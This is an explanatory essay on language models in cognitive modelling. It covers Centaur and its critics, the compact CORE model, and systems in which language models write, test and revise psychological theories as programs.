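Bayesian models and reinforcement-learning models, which describe how people learn from reward, usually cover one kind of experiment each. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues aimed to cover them all with one network. They collected 160 experiments on memory, decisions, learning and other abilities, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote out each session in plain English. They then took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, kept those weights fixed, and trained a small set of added weights, about 0.15% as many, to predict each participant's next choice.

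They tested the result on the tenth of participants they had kept out of training. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better:

| Model | Score | Equivalent probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Established cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

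Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments left out of its training. One gave a familiar planning task a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another had people choose among three options, where the training experiments had offered two. Centaur also outperformed the established cognitive model on both. Binz and colleagues then had it play through some experiments on its own, without a real person's earlier choices as input, and it explored unfamiliar options about as people do.

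### The case against Centaur

Jeffrey Bowers, who had criticized deep networks as models of vision, and his colleagues called Centaur "a model without a theory". It could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and it would report responding within a millisecond when prompted to. They argued that such a system can match human choices in ordinary experiments without working like a mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes the inference from matching behaviour to matching mechanisms.

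In 2025 Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a more specific doubt, about whether Centaur understands the tasks. They removed the task instructions from the transcripts, or replaced them with an order to keep choosing one particular answer. A model that understood the task should then have stopped predicting what the original participants did. Centaur's predictions got worse, but on some tasks they were still better than those of the established cognitive models. This is probably because a person's earlier choices are a good guide to the next one, and a network trained on ten million choices learns many such regularities. Centaur evidently uses the instructions to some extent, since its accuracy fell, but accurate predictions for a person outside its training data are not evidence that it understood what that person was asked to do.

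In the *Nature* paper itself, Binz and colleagues partly answered the complaint about explanation by using Centaur as a guide to what a good theory should be able to predict. For a task in which people choose between two products rated by several experts, they asked a language model to suggest a short, readable model, looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the readable model missed, and revised the readable model by hand. The final version predicted choices about as well as Centaur. Their best evidence that Centaur does more than continue a person's pattern comes from the simulated experiments, which cover only a few tasks.

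Binz and Schulz, who helped make Centaur, class it among models that "remain black-box engines" in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026). They offer a replacement called CORE, which has 452,608 weights to Centaur's 70 billion. CORE reads a transcript as a sequence of speech sounds and passes it through six layers of memory. Each memory is a grid of weights that starts empty for every participant. At each step, the layer compares its input with what the memory predicts and stores only the difference, while older contents fade. This is the delta rule applied within a single session, except that the network sets the learning rate and rate of forgetting from the context.

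Binz and Schulz trained CORE on seven million choices from 137 experiments. They then tested it on about 600,000 choices by other people in the same experiments. CORE gave the choices people actually made an average probability (geometric mean) of 64%, while an ordinary transformer of the same shape gave them 58% and Centaur 52%. Centaur had been trained on the earlier collection, so its lower score is probably due in part to unfamiliar data. When CORE played through the experiments itself, it reproduced 50 of the 67 published effects that also appeared in the human data. A version without forgetting reproduced 42, and a version with a single layer reproduced 22. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, which depend on what people learn outside the laboratory. It also had trouble with planning, for which it has no mechanism.

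CORE's parts come from psychology, and each can be removed to see what it contributes, which is an improvement over Centaur. But its learning rates still come from a grid of weights trained on millions of choices, and Binz and Schulz acknowledge that the model's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not".

### Language models that write theories

Another group of researchers keeps the language model out of the theory altogether. It writes a short program, and the program has to predict the choices. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, use a loop of four steps:

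1. A prompt gives the language model a description of the task, some participants' choices and a template for the code.
2. The language model writes three candidate models as Python functions.
3. Ordinary software fits each function's adjustable numbers to other participants' choices and scores the fit, with a penalty for every adjustable number. This score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, and lower is better.
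4. The best program so far goes into the next prompt, and the loop runs again, ten times in all.

In one task, participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts with known reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The winning program multiplies each good rating by the expert's reliability, then by a discount once for each step down the list from the most reliable expert. Suppose only the best expert likes product A and the other three like product B. With a discount of 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so the program chooses B. With a discount of 0.5, B scores 0.4 + 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.65, so the program chooses A. Psychologists had treated weighing all the evidence and trusting the best expert as separate strategies, but in this program they are two settings of the discount. The program scored 39.4, against 52.0 for the best published model, which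 has four such numbers.

#### Searching for longer

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, replaced the short loop with an evolutionary search, in which the language model keeps altering the best programs found so far. The resulting programs outperformed the best hand-made models of reward learning in three species. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended the method to five sets of data from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies, and ran each search for 100,000 steps. The first stage rewards only accuracy, and the second rewards the simplest program that reaches a minimum accuracy, judged by the number of distinct variables and operations in the code.

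On average, the most accurate programs predicted held-out subjects as well as recurrent neural networks, which earlier symbolic models of learning had never matched. They predicted better than the networks on three data sets and worse, by 0.9 percentage points, on the human one. They were about 13 times as complex as the hand-made models and nearly unreadable. The simplest programs from the second stage were easier to read than the hand-made models and usually more accurate.

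Some of the programs contained ideas that nobody had proposed for these tasks. In the human experiment, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys to earn between 1 and 100 points. The textbook rule moves the value of the pressed key part of the way towards each new reward. The discovered program overwrites the pressed key's value with the latest reward and moves the values of the other keys towards a running average of recent rewards. Suppose that all values start at 50, that every partial move goes halfway, and that someone presses the same key twice, earning 80 points and then 50:

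| Rule | Pressed key | Other keys | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 57.5 | 50 | Press it again |
| Discovered | 50 | 57.5 | Switch |

Under the discovered rule, an older reward encourages switching, because it now affects only the other keys. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found this pattern. This finding is better evidence for the program than the program's accuracy, because the search was not aimed at the pattern and the standard theory predicts the opposite.

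#### Programs that cheat

A search that rewards accuracy can select programs that are accurate for the wrong reasons. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) shows how easily a program can use information that the participant never had. In Python, asking for item −1 of a list returns the last item, so a program that looks back one trial from the first trial reads the outcome of the final one. The paper's system, DisCo, scrambles the later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. It also removes adjustable parameters that duplicate one another, because a "learning rate" can't be interpreted if another parameter could have the same effect.

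With these checks, DisCo's programs still beat standard models of planning (an average BIC of 221 against 255, where lower is better), learning (71 against 76) and memory (52 against 62). For learning and memory, the search did better without starting from the textbook model, which suggests that a familiar theory can limit a language model's search, as it can a psychologist's. Without the check for impossible information, the programs' adjustable numbers were less consistently related to people's scores on separate psychological measures.

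#### From programs to experiments

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which language models also run the experiments. AutoCog compares two theories at a time, each written as a program with a verbal explanation. It designs choices that the two theories predict differently, pays people online to make them, and rewrites the theory that predicted those choices less accurately. It concluded from experiments where expert ratings could take several values that people are more sensitive to the difference between 0 and 1 than between 4 and 5.

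Jagadish and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested them on new participants. If one product is rated 1, 4, 2 and 2 and another 0, 5, 2 and 2, each has a one-point advantage, and a theory that adds up ratings treats them as equal. Across such pairs, people chose the product with the advantage at the low end (here the first) 58% of the time. The second prediction was that raising all the ratings equally would weaken a preference. This effect was much smaller, at about 3 percentage points, and barely reached statistical significance. The overall effect is real but modest. Economists have long described people's response to money in the same way, but the finding is new for this kind of choice.

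Language models are trained on the psychological literature, so they might just repeat it. Jagadish and colleagues tested this by simulating participants who followed odd strategies, such as alternating between the options or trusting the worst expert. AutoCog identified most of the strategies within five rounds. It needed 20 rounds to get close to two others, including going against the majority of experts, so its starting assumptions evidently slow it down but don't limit it to familiar strategies.

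### Programs for people's mistakes

Reward learning and product choices require little more than keeping a few running totals. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied a task that requires structure, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. LeGris and colleagues started with 6,261 different wrong answers that people had given. For each one, a language model edited a few lines of a program that solved the puzzle, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

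The method reproduced about half of the wrong attempts. An earlier search of every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, had reproduced about a quarter. The programs for wrong answers were also simpler than the correct ones. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, they were 19% shorter than the originals, compared with 5% when the same procedure had to reproduce the right answer. One puzzle requires finding which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern fits its surroundings. Many people apparently flipped the pattern or turned it upside down instead, and replacing the search with a fixed flip makes 14 lines of the program unnecessary. About a fifth of the modelled mistakes came from rules that fit some of the examples but not others.

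Large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems at length, made the same kinds of mistakes. The evidence has a limit that the prediction studies do not share, because the language model is given the wrong answer before it writes the program, and several programs often fit. A program is unlikely to reproduce a whole grid exactly by luck, but one written after the answer is known does not predict it. LeGris and colleagues also note that the program describes the rule a person ended up with, not how they found it. They suggest adding think-aloud records, the kind of evidence Newell and Simon collected from S3.

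### What remains of the old opposition

In these studies a neural network writes the symbolic theory, and the score it has to match often comes from another network. The word "symbolic" is also used more loosely. The program for the four keys has none of the structured parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn required. It keeps a few numbers and updates them after each reward, as a very small network could. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) started with networks and reached very similar models. Its networks, which have one to four units, often predict choices better than classical models do. On tasks like these, a short program and a tiny network can express the same theory.

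The older disagreement still matters for handwritten characters and grid puzzles, where the programs do have parts that recombine. There, a symbolic theory can predict that people who make mistakes have usually changed or dropped part of the rule. A list of running totals cannot make that prediction.

The models now differ at least as sharply in how many tasks each one covers. Kasenberg and colleagues obtained a different program for each of their five datasets, although the tasks looked alike, and they suggest that the tasks may call on different mental processes. Newell complained in 1973 about this pattern of a new theory for every experiment. Centaur and CORE each cover over a hundred experiments, but nobody can yet tell from their weights why they make the predictions they do. ACT-R has long combined one fixed set of mechanisms with readable rules, but a modeller has to write the rules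 for each task. A language model could write them instead, using the same loop of writing, fitting and scoring.

These scores do not show that a brain works as the programs do. Kasenberg and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses and suggest tests that go beyond behaviour. The usual model of monkeys choosing among pictures adds a novelty bonus to the value of a new picture, so the two fade together. The discovered programs keep novelty and reward in separate variables that fade at different rates. If this is right, recordings from the monkeys' brains should show two signals where the usual model predicts one.
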